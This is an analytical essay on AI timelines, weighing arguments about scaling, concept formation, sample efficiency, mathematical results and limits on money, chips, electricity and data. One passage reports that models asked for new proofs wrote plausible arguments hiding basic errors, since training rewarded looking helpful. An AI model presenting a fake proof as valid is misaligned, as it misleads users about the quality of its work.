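Nesov's first sign was that scaling stops producing novel capabilities. GPT-4.5 came closest to showing this, and anyone who looked only at pretraining in early 2025 had grounds to lower their estimate. Mythos has since provided some evidence that scaling still produces new capabilities, because Anthropic's scores jumped when it moved to a larger family of models. But the sign is now hard to check, because developers scale up pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference together while also changing their methods, and outsiders can rarely tell which of these produced a new capability.

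Whether the third sign, a year or two without a significant breakthrough, has appeared depends on what counts as a breakthrough. One reasonable definition is a new method that takes models from usually failing to often succeeding at a broad class of tasks, and that other developers then reproduce. Reasoning models clearly qualify, and long contexts arguably do. If long contexts don't count, the gap before o1 lasted 18 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to o1's in September 2024. Fourteen of those months came after Nesov's comment.

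In the example with Bayes' rule, where a live pool produces one breakthrough a year, one empty year lowered the estimate from 80% to 62%. The arrival of o1 two months later would have raised it to 93%. Someone following the rule would have been most pessimistic just before the biggest advance of the period. The rule still gave better than even odds at that point, so this isn't a flaw in it, but a gap of one year is weak evidence.

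The length of the gap after o1 depends on whether one counts agents. Agents went from novelty to everyday tool during 2025, and improved so steadily that no single date stands out. If they count, the gap up to December 2026 is between one and two years. If only changes as large as Demski's two pivots count, the gap is 27 months, longer than the 22 months between the pivots.

Suppose a live pool produces one such pivot every 22 months and a spent pool produces one every ten years. If we again start with an 80% probability that the pool is live, 27 months without a pivot lower it to about 59%. On the strictest reading, Nesov's third sign has appeared, even though measured capability rose quickly throughout the same period. Developers were getting more out of the methods they had, and they may also have found new ones without disclosing them.

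## What current systems still lack, and whether it matters

Benson-Tilsen thinks developers are getting language models to cover more and more of what people have written down or can easily check. This can explain why scores kept rising after o1 even though no developer announced another training method of similar importance. He predicts that the gains will shrink and eventually stop as developers run out of such knowledge, because he thinks the models lack the ability that produced it.

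### Where a model's concepts come from

Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT in 2023, argued that language models have fixed, partial concepts. Like a person, a model can combine its concepts in new ways and draw conclusions from them. People also rework an idea when it doesn't quite fit a new situation, which he thinks a trained model can't do. In his view, there will be analogies that the model can't recognise or use, including many that people handle easily, and more training gives it more partial concepts, nearly all taken from the data.

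His example in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a chair. Children work out largely for themselves what chairs are, and later attach the word to that idea. He calls this gaining an idea "originarily". It counts even if the idea isn't new to the world, as when someone independently reinvents a centuries-old method. Language models mostly copy the concept from people who already had it. He thinks the question of whether AGI is near is mostly about this ability.

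Text may not be enough for a model to pick up the ability, because it leaves out most of the process. Mathematicians publish the finished proof but not the dozens of half-ideas they dropped after ten seconds. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they think, but Benson-Tilsen regards them as exceptions and doubts that people can observe their own thinking in enough detail.

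He also points out that evolution selected human brains for whatever worked over a whole life, whether the mental operation took half a second or five years, while AI developers mostly reward short tasks. He would therefore expect developers to produce lopsided systems that are far better than people at some things and strangely weak at others.

Demski agrees that current systems are lopsided, but he expects training on reasoning to fix much of this. A model that has to prove harder and harder theorems will eventually need to invent abstractions in its chain of thought, and training will reinforce the ones that help. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is modest evidence for this view, because it learned through reinforcement learning to recheck its work, without any human examples. Rechecking is a simple habit, though, and the model learned it on problems whose answers a program could check.

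The LessWrong user Raemon questioned whether new concepts are what matters. Raemon thinks intelligence mostly consists of combining concepts, and that very smart people think faster, have better building blocks and search more efficiently for useful combinations. On this view, current models mainly lack persistence and the habit of noticing when they are doing a fake version of the work. If this is right, a model needs roughly what Nesov thinks AI researchers need, a stock of parts and a good sense of which combinations to try. Benson-Tilsen replied that we can learn little about what intelligence consists of from differences between people, since nearly all children already have nearly all of it.

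Benson-Tilsen had earlier suggested an experiment in which developers would remove everything related to angular momentum from the training data, but leave in momentum and rotation. He said he would be surprised if the resulting model could answer questions about angular momentum after seeing some examples. Two years later another commenter, Nick Tarleton, said he would expect a reasoning model to notice that the same quantity, r × p, kept turning up in the problems. Benson-Tilsen then admitted that he wouldn't be very surprised if the model succeeded, and called his own example confused. People had studied angular momentum in detail long before anyone wrote down the cross product (the "×" in the formula), so it isn't clear what the developers would have to delete.

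This is a weakness in his case. He says he understands the missing ability only "pre-theoretically", and when somebody makes an example precise enough to test, he tends to find that it wasn't quite what he meant. He could still be right, because people can often recognise something they can't define. But it's hard to say what would prove him wrong, so outsiders should probably trust the argument less.

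### What a good answer shows

A person who speaks sensibly about category theory can probably also recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting, or drop one property from a definition and say what still holds. Benson-Tilsen thinks people can't infer the same about language models, because developers have optimised them to produce the sentences that people normally take as evidence of understanding.

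He compares language models to search engines. Someone who had never heard of search and didn't know that people had written the text on the screen might conclude that computers had suddenly learned to write excellent poetry. "Capabilities" would have made a huge jump, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate from that to computers writing novels. He has a similar objection to extending charts of AI progress. If carriages had one horse, then two, then four, then eight, nobody should conclude that horses will eventually pull a skyscraper. People later built much more powerful vehicles, but they had to invent engines first.

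Demski had noticed the gap between fluent explanation and real skill in his own conversations with models. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, he got plausible arguments with a basic error in the middle, and the error was only harder to find with newer models. But he blamed their training, which rewards models for doing what users ask, so a model that can't find a proof writes something that looks like one. He thought training in intellectual honesty might solve the problem.

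If models can't apply mathematics beyond textbook examples, they should keep failing at new theorems, but if they can and have learned bad habits, they should improve a lot once developers reward valid proofs. By late 2026 models had proved many new theorems, so Demski was closer to the truth on this point. Benson-Tilsen can still argue that proving a theorem isn't the same as having the idea that made people want to prove it.

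### Learning from less data

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Developers train current models on trillions of words. Children reach adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing around 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

People draw two conclusions from this, which Benson-Tilsen distinguishes. The first is that an AI that learns slowly will need enormous amounts of data and computing power to do research. The second is that if a model needed a thousand times as much text as a person to acquire a skill, its having the skill is little evidence that it can learn the way people do, which also produces new insights. He mainly means the second, so pointing out that developers can obtain the extra data doesn't answer his argument.

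But he says he doesn't "lean super heavily" on sample efficiency. If a system performed like GPT-4 after training on less than ten times what a well-read adult has read, he would be confused and somewhat more scared, but he wouldn't conclude that AGI was about to arrive. He also doesn't think poor sample efficiency is strong evidence that AGI is far away.

Demski had thought that transformers needed to memorise many cases where a person would learn one rule. He changed his mind when he read about BabyLM, a yearly challenge, begun in 2023, to train language models on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words. He called it broadly successful because small transformers had reached about the level of GPT-2 on a human-scale amount of text, which his earlier view would have ruled out. He suggested that a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level. Benson-Tilsen replied, in effect, that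 GPT-2 is much worse than a person, and asked what the point was.

Bazin and colleagues compared results from several years of the challenge and related studies. The most common test, BLiMP, shows a model pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and measures how often the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| Learner | Words of training text | Score on BLiMP |
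|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, the best entry | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | close to 90% |
| Adults' answers combined | | 96% |

These scores are respectable, but the models did much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front. A learner following the rule "move the first auxiliary verb" would instead say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Models of the GPT-2 design hardly beat chance on tests of question formation, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models prefer rules about word order or rules about sentence structure. The winner among models trained on 100 million words slightly preferred rules about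 structure, but most entries preferred rules about word order.

The comparison also favors the models in one way, because entrants are allowed to go through their text ten times. A model with 100 million words can therefore process a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. But children can see what people are talking about and ask questions.

BabyLM therefore shows that a transformer can learn decent grammar without trillions of words, but not that the rest of the gap is only a matter of budget. The models fall furthest behind people where they need a general rule but have few examples, which is roughly what Benson-Tilsen would predict. But these models were tiny, and larger ones usually learn more from the same data, so Demski's extrapolation could still be right.

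### Learning after release

Current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their work after release. Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters when they release it, so the model can use what it works out during a task only while that information stays in its context or its notes. After six months in a job, a model has a longer file of notes but hasn't learned the job as a human employee would have.

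Models can do more with notes and long contexts than one might expect. Gemini translated into Kalamang after reading a grammar book, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of most of the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions. The second result is harder for Benson-Tilsen to explain, because nobody had written down the rules for the model. But the games are small, and working out a hundred of them doesn't make a model better at the next one unless its developers retrain it or it can use its notes.

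Benson-Tilsen's post lists continual learning among the things people say are the last missing piece for AGI, along with memory, self-play and learning to learn. He expects that continuing to train a model by present methods would not be enough, because the model would still need too many examples to form each concept. As with AlphaZero's self-play, researchers may produce a weak version of continual learning and conclude that they have the whole thing.

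Several famous researchers also think that something important is missing, and three of them discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in the autumn of 2025. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that language models imitate people and don't learn from what happens after they act. He wants systems that learn continually from experience. Sutskever said that models generalise much worse than people do, and guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed the lack of continual learning among several faults he thought would take about ten years to fix. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, would rather train systems to predict how the world behaves. The French outlet Alliancy quoted him in September 2026 as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

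People often cite these four together as sceptics, but they disagree about timing. Sutskever expects present methods to stall but still thinks AGI could come soon, with a range that starts in 2030. Karpathy expects slower progress, made more by repairing current systems than by replacing them. Sutton and LeCun object to the method itself, and their objections don't imply any date. None of the four gives much support to a median as late as 2075.

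### How long a new method might take

The Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* assumes, for the sake of argument, that language models will never become AGI and that the field needs a new paradigm, then discusses how long one would take to arrive.

The essay uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which says that something that has lasted T years will typically last about another T. One version of the rule gives

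P(new paradigm within t years) = t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old when the essay appeared, so T = 9, which gives a 50% chance of an equally important invention within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, which gives a 25% chance of an invention as important as deep learning within about five years. Many people who think language models are enough expect AGI in three to five years, so the need for a new paradigm isn't a good reason to dismiss the possibility of AGI by the early 2030s.

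This is a good answer to anyone who goes straight from "language models can't do it" to "it's decades away". But the estimate is very rough, because it depends heavily on which invention one starts from. The essay's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron (1967), the earlier network from which deep learning developed. If AGI needs an idea as basic as that, the 25% point is nearly 20 years away.

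The number of missing ideas matters even more. With T = 9, the chance of one new paradigm within five years is 36%. If AGI needs two, one after the other, and each wait follows the same rule, the chance of getting both in that time falls to about 8%. Benson-Tilsen thinks several ideas are probably missing, so he could accept this calculation and still keep his long timeline.

The essay also argues that a new paradigm would catch up quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to build bigger and bigger models, and the hardware for very large ones now exists. The essay predicts that if language models stall, companies will try the alternatives they already have, and after a few months of confusion, progress will resume where it stopped.

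That assumes one of those alternatives works, which Benson-Tilsen doubts. It is also hard to reconcile with another of the essay's arguments. The essay cites the rapid growth in the number of AI researchers as a reason the next paradigm may come sooner than Lindy's Law suggests. But if leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving, as the essay also says, many of those extra researchers aren't looking for one.

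### Fixing one failure at a time

Demski argues that developers can keep retrying, and contrasts their work with AI safety, which people sometimes liken to whack-a-mole. The first serious problem that safety researchers miss could kill everyone, whereas one missed in ordinary AI development only leads to a disappointing product.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that repeated attempts will produce systems that do more and more tasks, but he doesn't see why any of them should become creative if nothing in the process is aimed at creativity. Demski answers that models are already slightly creative and will become more so as they grow. He also worries that people will keep redefining "creative" as whatever AI can't do yet. Both have a point. "Slightly creative" may only mean that a model has recombined things from its data, but if a critic calls every success uncreative after the fact, no result could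 count as evidence against the critic's view.

A commenter on the dialogue thought that Benson-Tilsen had picked the wrong weakness and that models were much worse at acting than at thinking. Claude had run a small vending-machine business very badly and struggled with Pokémon, a children's game. The commenter promised to change position if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours, a level he or she apparently considered some way off. Less than a year later, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, the best published measure, reached at least 16 hours. Whether METR's tasks are realistic enough is debatable, since Naam's data from inside AI companies show far shorter horizons.

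Another commenter pointed out that developers only got this kind of training for agents to work in late 2024. On that view, the models of 2026 would give a first reasonable look at its limits, which would not be clear until 2027.

Retrying takes money and time, and Demski's forecast relies heavily on new methods. If developers did nothing until July 2030 except increase the compute of training runs 568-fold, he would put the chance of what he calls ASI at no more than 10%. By the end of the dialogue, he had lowered his overall estimate for 2030 from 50% to about 30%. Most of that 30% therefore depends on developers finding one or two more changes as big as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

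### Proving theorems and forming concepts

The first of Benson-Tilsen's three tests from early 2025 was whether a model could come up with many interesting mathematical concepts unaided. Mathematics is the best place to check his view because AI has made so much progress in it since then.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems with answers that can be checked automatically. On its hardest tier, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. Epoch declared the tier saturated. This is solid evidence that models can solve such problems, but mathematicians had written the problems and already knew the answers.

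Other results were new to everybody. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) includes the disproof in a run of real advances that summer, along with two results in cryptanalysis from Anthropic and ten mathematical results from OpenAI. It describes most of the advances as either counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove or new uses of known techniques. Anthropic also published Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which did not succeed.

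Then, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it provided many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone can run this check without having to trust OpenAI, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The Next Web reported that the collection includes a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. It also reported that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results without Lean proofs. Specialists need to check those results before they can be considered theorems.

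A Lean proof also doesn't establish whether a result is interesting, let alone whether it contains a new concept. Benson-Tilsen made this distinction in 2023 when asked whether he would be impressed by a model that solved a problem by introducing a new definition. He said not necessarily, because a short program could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and a few would probably be new and useful. He would be impressed if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature. Mathematicians have used curvature for centuries to ask questions they couldn't have asked without it.

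Proving a theorem and forming a concept are hard to separate in practice, since a difficult proof often needs a new idea. The Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, quoted in Nature, compared one AI proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". If mathematicians start to use the proof's approach in other problems, it may come to count as a small new concept. Humans also do famous work with methods that most experts already know. In 2014 Thomas Royen, a retired statistician, used such methods to prove a conjecture that had defeated experts for decades.

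Still, models seem much weaker at building theory than at proving theorems. The mathematician Daniel Litt sees little sign that they build theory on their own, according to a reader's comment on the blog post *it's in the literature*. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that machines now produce a real but narrow part of mathematics. Collas follows William Thurston, a Fields medallist who thought that mathematicians' job was to advance human understanding and that proofs were only one way to do it.

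Unlike Benson-Tilsen, Litt says in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that the main obstacle to good autonomous research is that models can't do tasks that take a person six months. He doesn't think this is specific to mathematics. If he is right, models may begin to build theories once they can work for long enough, without any new idea about intelligence. The public competitions can't show whether he is right. First Proof, described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), gave entrants one week to get their models to solve ten research-level questions. A week is far too short to build a theory, and the organisers had already chosen the questions.

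On the public evidence, models had not met the first test by late 2026, though they had come much closer than most people expected in early 2025. The 722 manuscripts could easily contain a few definitions that mathematicians will later find useful, but it would take years to find out.

### Science done alone, and 300 times less data

The second test was insightful science done without help. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The *New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Whoever deserves the credit, Claude didn't do the science alone. Anthropic itself says that Claude helped, and Claude had information from people who already knew a great deal about the subject.

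If mathematics counts as science, the unit distance result is a stronger candidate. It answered a famous question in a way experts had not expected. Benson-Tilsen could reply that Erdős supplied the question, and that insight often means finding the right question. But "insightful science" doesn't obviously exclude answering other people's questions, and a reader could reasonably think models had passed this test by late 2026.

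The third test was to match the models of early 2025 with 300 times less training data. Benson-Tilsen later said he should have written 1,000 or 3,000 times, because he had in mind a model trained on about ten times as many books as a well-read person gets through by the age of 40. That is a much stricter limit than the one he wrote. For a model trained on 15 trillion words, 300 times less data is 50 billion words, or half a million books of 100,000 words each. A person who reads 50 books a year from age 10 to 40 finishes 1,500. Ten times that many books contain 1.5 billion words, which is 10,000 times less than 15 trillion.

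No public result comes close to either version. The BabyLM models use less data than that, but they are far less capable than the models of 2025. Developers have had little reason to try, since they could still collect more text or generate it.

As an example of meeting only the letter of this test, Benson-Tilsen described a small model that needs little data of its own because it learns from the internal activity of a large one. He said one could just as well copy the large model's parameters and claim to have used no data. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style writing that a much larger language model produced.

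### Pace's three years

In 2023 Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, took Benson-Tilsen's view to imply that language models would not produce any new, useful concept that was widely adopted in an existing industry or research field within three years. Wide adoption could mean, for example, that more than 10% of people in the field used the concept, or that a paper about it was widely cited. On Pace's reading, if a model did produce such a concept, the end would be near. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, but said there might be "lame edge cases" in which a model helped a little. He said he would be really alarmed if a model produced concepts as good as a human scientist's at a similar rate.

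No clear example had appeared by the time the three years ended in July 2026, so the prediction held. Benson-Tilsen deserves some credit, because it was a risky prediction to make four months after GPT-4, when many people expected models to transform science quickly.

The July 2026 test is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 than its date suggests. Researchers take time to adopt a concept, so for a tenth of a field to be using one by July 2026, a model would probably have had to come up with it by 2024 or early 2025, before the best reasoning models existed. The unit distance result was two months old at the deadline. Any new ideas in it, or in the 722 manuscripts, would count only in a test with a later deadline.

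### Whether AI research needs new concepts

Demski's fallback argument is that models may not need the missing ability, at least at first. They only need the skills that speed up AI research, and faster research can then supply the rest. He thinks the field has always had far more ideas than it could test. A professor with a vision of how a mind might work could need 30 years and several generations of graduate students to build it. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could test every neglected idea in the literature and combine the ones that worked, even if the AI itself never had an original thought.

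This is Nesov's argument with much cheaper experiments. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI will speed up the relevant research, but thinks the speedup is unlikely to be much more than a factor of two. In his view, the necessary ideas come from years of struggle with a problem, and most people never have one, so saving a researcher time doesn't produce ten times as many such ideas. He also thinks companies like OpenAI aren't working on these problems, so their speed makes little difference to him.

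METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that the pace of discovery had changed for mathematical results and for security flaws in software, but not clearly for better algorithms. METR collected the history of records for seven optimisation problems, including training a small language model quickly, improving the chess program Stockfish and compressing text. Language models had contributed to the records for two of the seven, but progress on none of the seven had sped up the way it had in mathematics.

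That counts against Demski's view, because finding better algorithms is much closer to AI research than number theory is, but it isn't decisive. People have worked on some of these problems for decades, so there may be little left to find, and METR mentions a group that used a language model to improve on the best known result in all five problems it attempted. Companies may also be keeping their best improvements secret. But if AI's main effect were to let researchers try every neglected idea quickly, the contest to train a small language model faster should be one of the first places to show it, and no such effect had appeared there by August 2026.

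## How long the inputs can keep growing

Testing more ideas takes chips, electricity and money as well as clever assistants. Nesov's second sign that the wave may be ending is that scaling reaches its economic limits. This sign is easier to forecast than the other two because factories and power stations take years to build and companies publish their budgets.

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity and chips were the tightest constraints. A year later, its *AI in 2030* found that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing at existing rates until the end of the decade. Looking further ahead in May 2026, Epoch AI called the growth of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon" in *Frontier labs don't use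 most AI compute (yet)*.

### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to *Financial Times* figures that Tom's Hardware reported. If they raised it by 77% every year, their spending in 2030 would be

$725 billion × 1.77⁴ ≈ $7.1 trillion

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the extrapolated spending would be 6 or 7% of it, or about 5% if the world economy grows by 5% a year in the meantime. In early 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Under the extrapolation, four companies would spend that much in a single year.

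The money would have to come from AI itself, since the companies with the largest data centres already put most of their operating profits into building more. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts the revenue of the leading AI developers at about $100 billion a year in autumn 2026. That revenue has more than tripled every year since 2022. If it keeps tripling and capital spending keeps growing by 77% a year, revenue will overtake the four companies' spending around the middle of 2030. If revenue keeps growing 5.5-fold a year, as it was in 2026, that will happen in 2028. The comparison is generous to AI, because developers spend much of their revenue on running the models. But it suggests that the "transformative commercial success" in Nesov's condition would mean, roughly, trillions of dollars a year within about four years.

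In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculates the cost of a single training system. A 2024 system cost $4–5 billion, and a 2026 system costs $22–28 billion. At the same rate of increase, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which he thought borderline plausible, and a 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he thought couldn't happen unless AI had become much more capable by then. Once funding stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, so its growth would drop from 3.55-fold a year to about 1.4-fold. The compute of frontier training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

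One commenter thought this too pessimistic, because factories would keep adding capacity even if investment levelled off. The commenter guessed that growth would be 1.56-fold a year, which shortens the 22 years to 17. Chip designers could also cut their profit margins. Nesov answered that removing the margins entirely would lower the cost of a system by 60% at most, which is equivalent to less than three years of progress at the slow rate.

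Investors may slow things down before the money runs out. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they prefer to pay for a smaller increase, wait for the products and then decide again. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each round of waiting takes:

| What the developer needs | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
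| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows by about a year with each tenfold increase in scale. On its 2025 trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. The delay had not appeared by 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, while the lead-time estimate used a trend of only 2.2-fold growth a year. Developers had also avoided some of the wait. Anthropic, for example, rented an entire data centre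 that xAI had already built.

### Chips

The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total stock of AI computing power. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, at the end of that year, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly fourfold growth a year. The world's stock tripled in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world total grows only while there is other people's compute to take over. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share is 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five. From then on, they can grow only as fast as the industry.

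More recent sales figures bring that date closer. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the two companies still quadruple theirs each year, their share rises from 20% to 82% in three years instead of five. One of the two growth rates would have to change around the end of 2028.

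Making more chips then becomes the problem. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all the leading AI chips. According to 80,000 Hours, their production could grow so quickly because they were displacing phone processors from TSMC's best production lines, and they now take up about half of that capacity. Their share can double only once more. After that, TSMC needs new factories, and only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines advanced enough to print the circuits. Even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute grows by 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 times a year.

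Nesov's commenter reached the same number, but assumed 30% more production and 20% better chips. Both are guesses about a decade that hasn't begun. TSMC spent only about $150 billion on capital investment over five years, so an AI industry with trillions in revenue could pay for a much faster expansion. But a new leading-edge factory takes four or five years, so an expansion decided on in 2028 would add few chips before 2032.

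Ord expects the slowdown sooner and wrote in 2026 of "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His reasons are similar. Compute grew so quickly because companies were spending more each year and redirecting existing chip factories, and both have limits.

### Electricity

AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as New York State uses at its peak. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chips' energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, if compute grows 2.5-fold to threefold a year, the power it needs roughly doubles each year. Five doublings would bring capacity to 960 gigawatts at the end of 2030, nearly four-fifths of the United States' current generating capacity.

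Official forecasters expect far less. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres of all types would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, a little under 3% of the world's electricity. That is an average of 108 gigawatts. Data centres don't run at full capacity all the time, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but that can't explain such a large gap. Either the agency's projection is badly wrong or the growth of compute will slow well before 2030.

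The largest single sites are growing even faster than the total. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. The difference almost exactly matches the 40% gain in efficiency. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. If the trend holds, the largest site will reach 9 gigawatts in mid-2029.

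In April 2025 Epoch AI had expected that size a year later. Its paper, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, compared 9 gigawatts to the output of nine nuclear reactors, which is more power than any existing industrial facility uses. OpenAI's Stargate project is supposed to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but across several sites, and only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026. Developers can split a training run between sites, and Epoch AI has described how a 10-gigawatt run might work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI and EPRI, a power-industry research institute, forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

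Electricity will probably limit growth less than chips will. It makes up a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the usual price and still want more of it. Power plants are slow to build, and local opposition or a shortage of electricians can delay them further. But many companies in many countries can build them, whereas only one company can build the best lithography machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips.

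### Text to learn from

Larger training runs also need more data. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates how much compute a leading company could use for pretraining each year and how much data would be best for that much compute. It assumes that a company can collect at most 200 trillion unique tokens.

| Year of model | Pretraining compute (operations) | Tokens wanted | Tokens wanted ÷ tokens available |
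|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion | 0.8 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 trillion | 1.75 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 trillion | 4.5 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1,800 trillion | 9 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 trillion | 10 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 trillion | 15 |

In these figures, compute grows about fourfold a year until 2029 and then only about 1.7-fold a year. The training run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 in its 2024 study would happen in 2031.

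The demand for data rises so steeply partly because many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which save compute by passing each token through only a small part of the network. The less of the network each token uses, the more tokens the model needs to make good use of the rest. Nesov estimates that the models of 2028 will need 240 tokens for every parameter a token passes through. An ordinary network needs about 40.

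When new text runs short, developers can keep training by going through the same text several times. In a 2023 experiment, five passes were nearly as good as five times as much new text, and there was some benefit up to about fifteen. Developers can also make the network larger than it would otherwise be. Nesov divides the shortfall equally between the two methods, so the 2031 model is 3.9 times larger than the ideal and is trained on its data 3.9 times. This wastes compute, but it is still better than using less compute.

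The experiment on repetition used fewer than a trillion tokens, and a commenter doubted that its result applies to datasets hundreds of times larger. For a model learning to work out what a building is for, ten thousand descriptions of different churches are more or less one example repeated ten thousand times. Others replied that the world contains a huge number of rare things. A model needs many more tokens to properly learn a fact that turns up once in every hundred billion, so even unoriginal text helps. Both points could be true, in which case more text would improve a model's knowledge of obscure facts more than its reasoning.

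Developers can also have models write the data. In the method 80,000 Hours describes, they give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that a program can confirm, and train the next model on those. This data is better than most of what is on the internet because it contains complete reasoning that ends in a correct answer. The method works well for mathematics and programming, but less well the harder the answers are to check. In Ord's example, an AI could learn to run a profitable café this way only after running 100,000 unprofitable ones. The data shortage is therefore least serious in the fields where models are already strongest, which fits Benson-Tilsen's picture of developers exhausting what people have written down or can easily check.

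Nesov still expects pretraining to produce visible gains. Allowing for the shortage of data, he guesses that the 2028 model will improve on the 2026 model by about as much as Anthropic's Mythos 5 improves on Sonnet 4.5, its mid-sized model of 2025. The gain over the next three years, to 2031, would be about two-thirds as large. Progress would therefore slow gradually rather than stop suddenly. The estimate leaves out any new methods that might be found in that time.

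### What slower compute does to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out how METR's time horizon would respond. In their model, a company uses its compute for training and for experiments. Better methods make each unit of training compute go further, and the company finds them by running experiments. Improvements get harder to find as methods get better, for the reasons that the models of search describe. The result is

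growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

- γ measures how much the time horizon rises when training compute does.
- λ measures how much faster methods improve when a company has more compute for experiments.
- β measures how quickly better methods become harder to find.

The 1 in the brackets stands for the direct effect of more training, and λ/β for the indirect effect through better methods. If all three quantities stay constant, the time horizon's growth is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

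If compute growth fell from fourfold a year to 1.56-fold, each doubling of compute would take 3.1 times as long. A time horizon that used to double every four months would then double about once a year.

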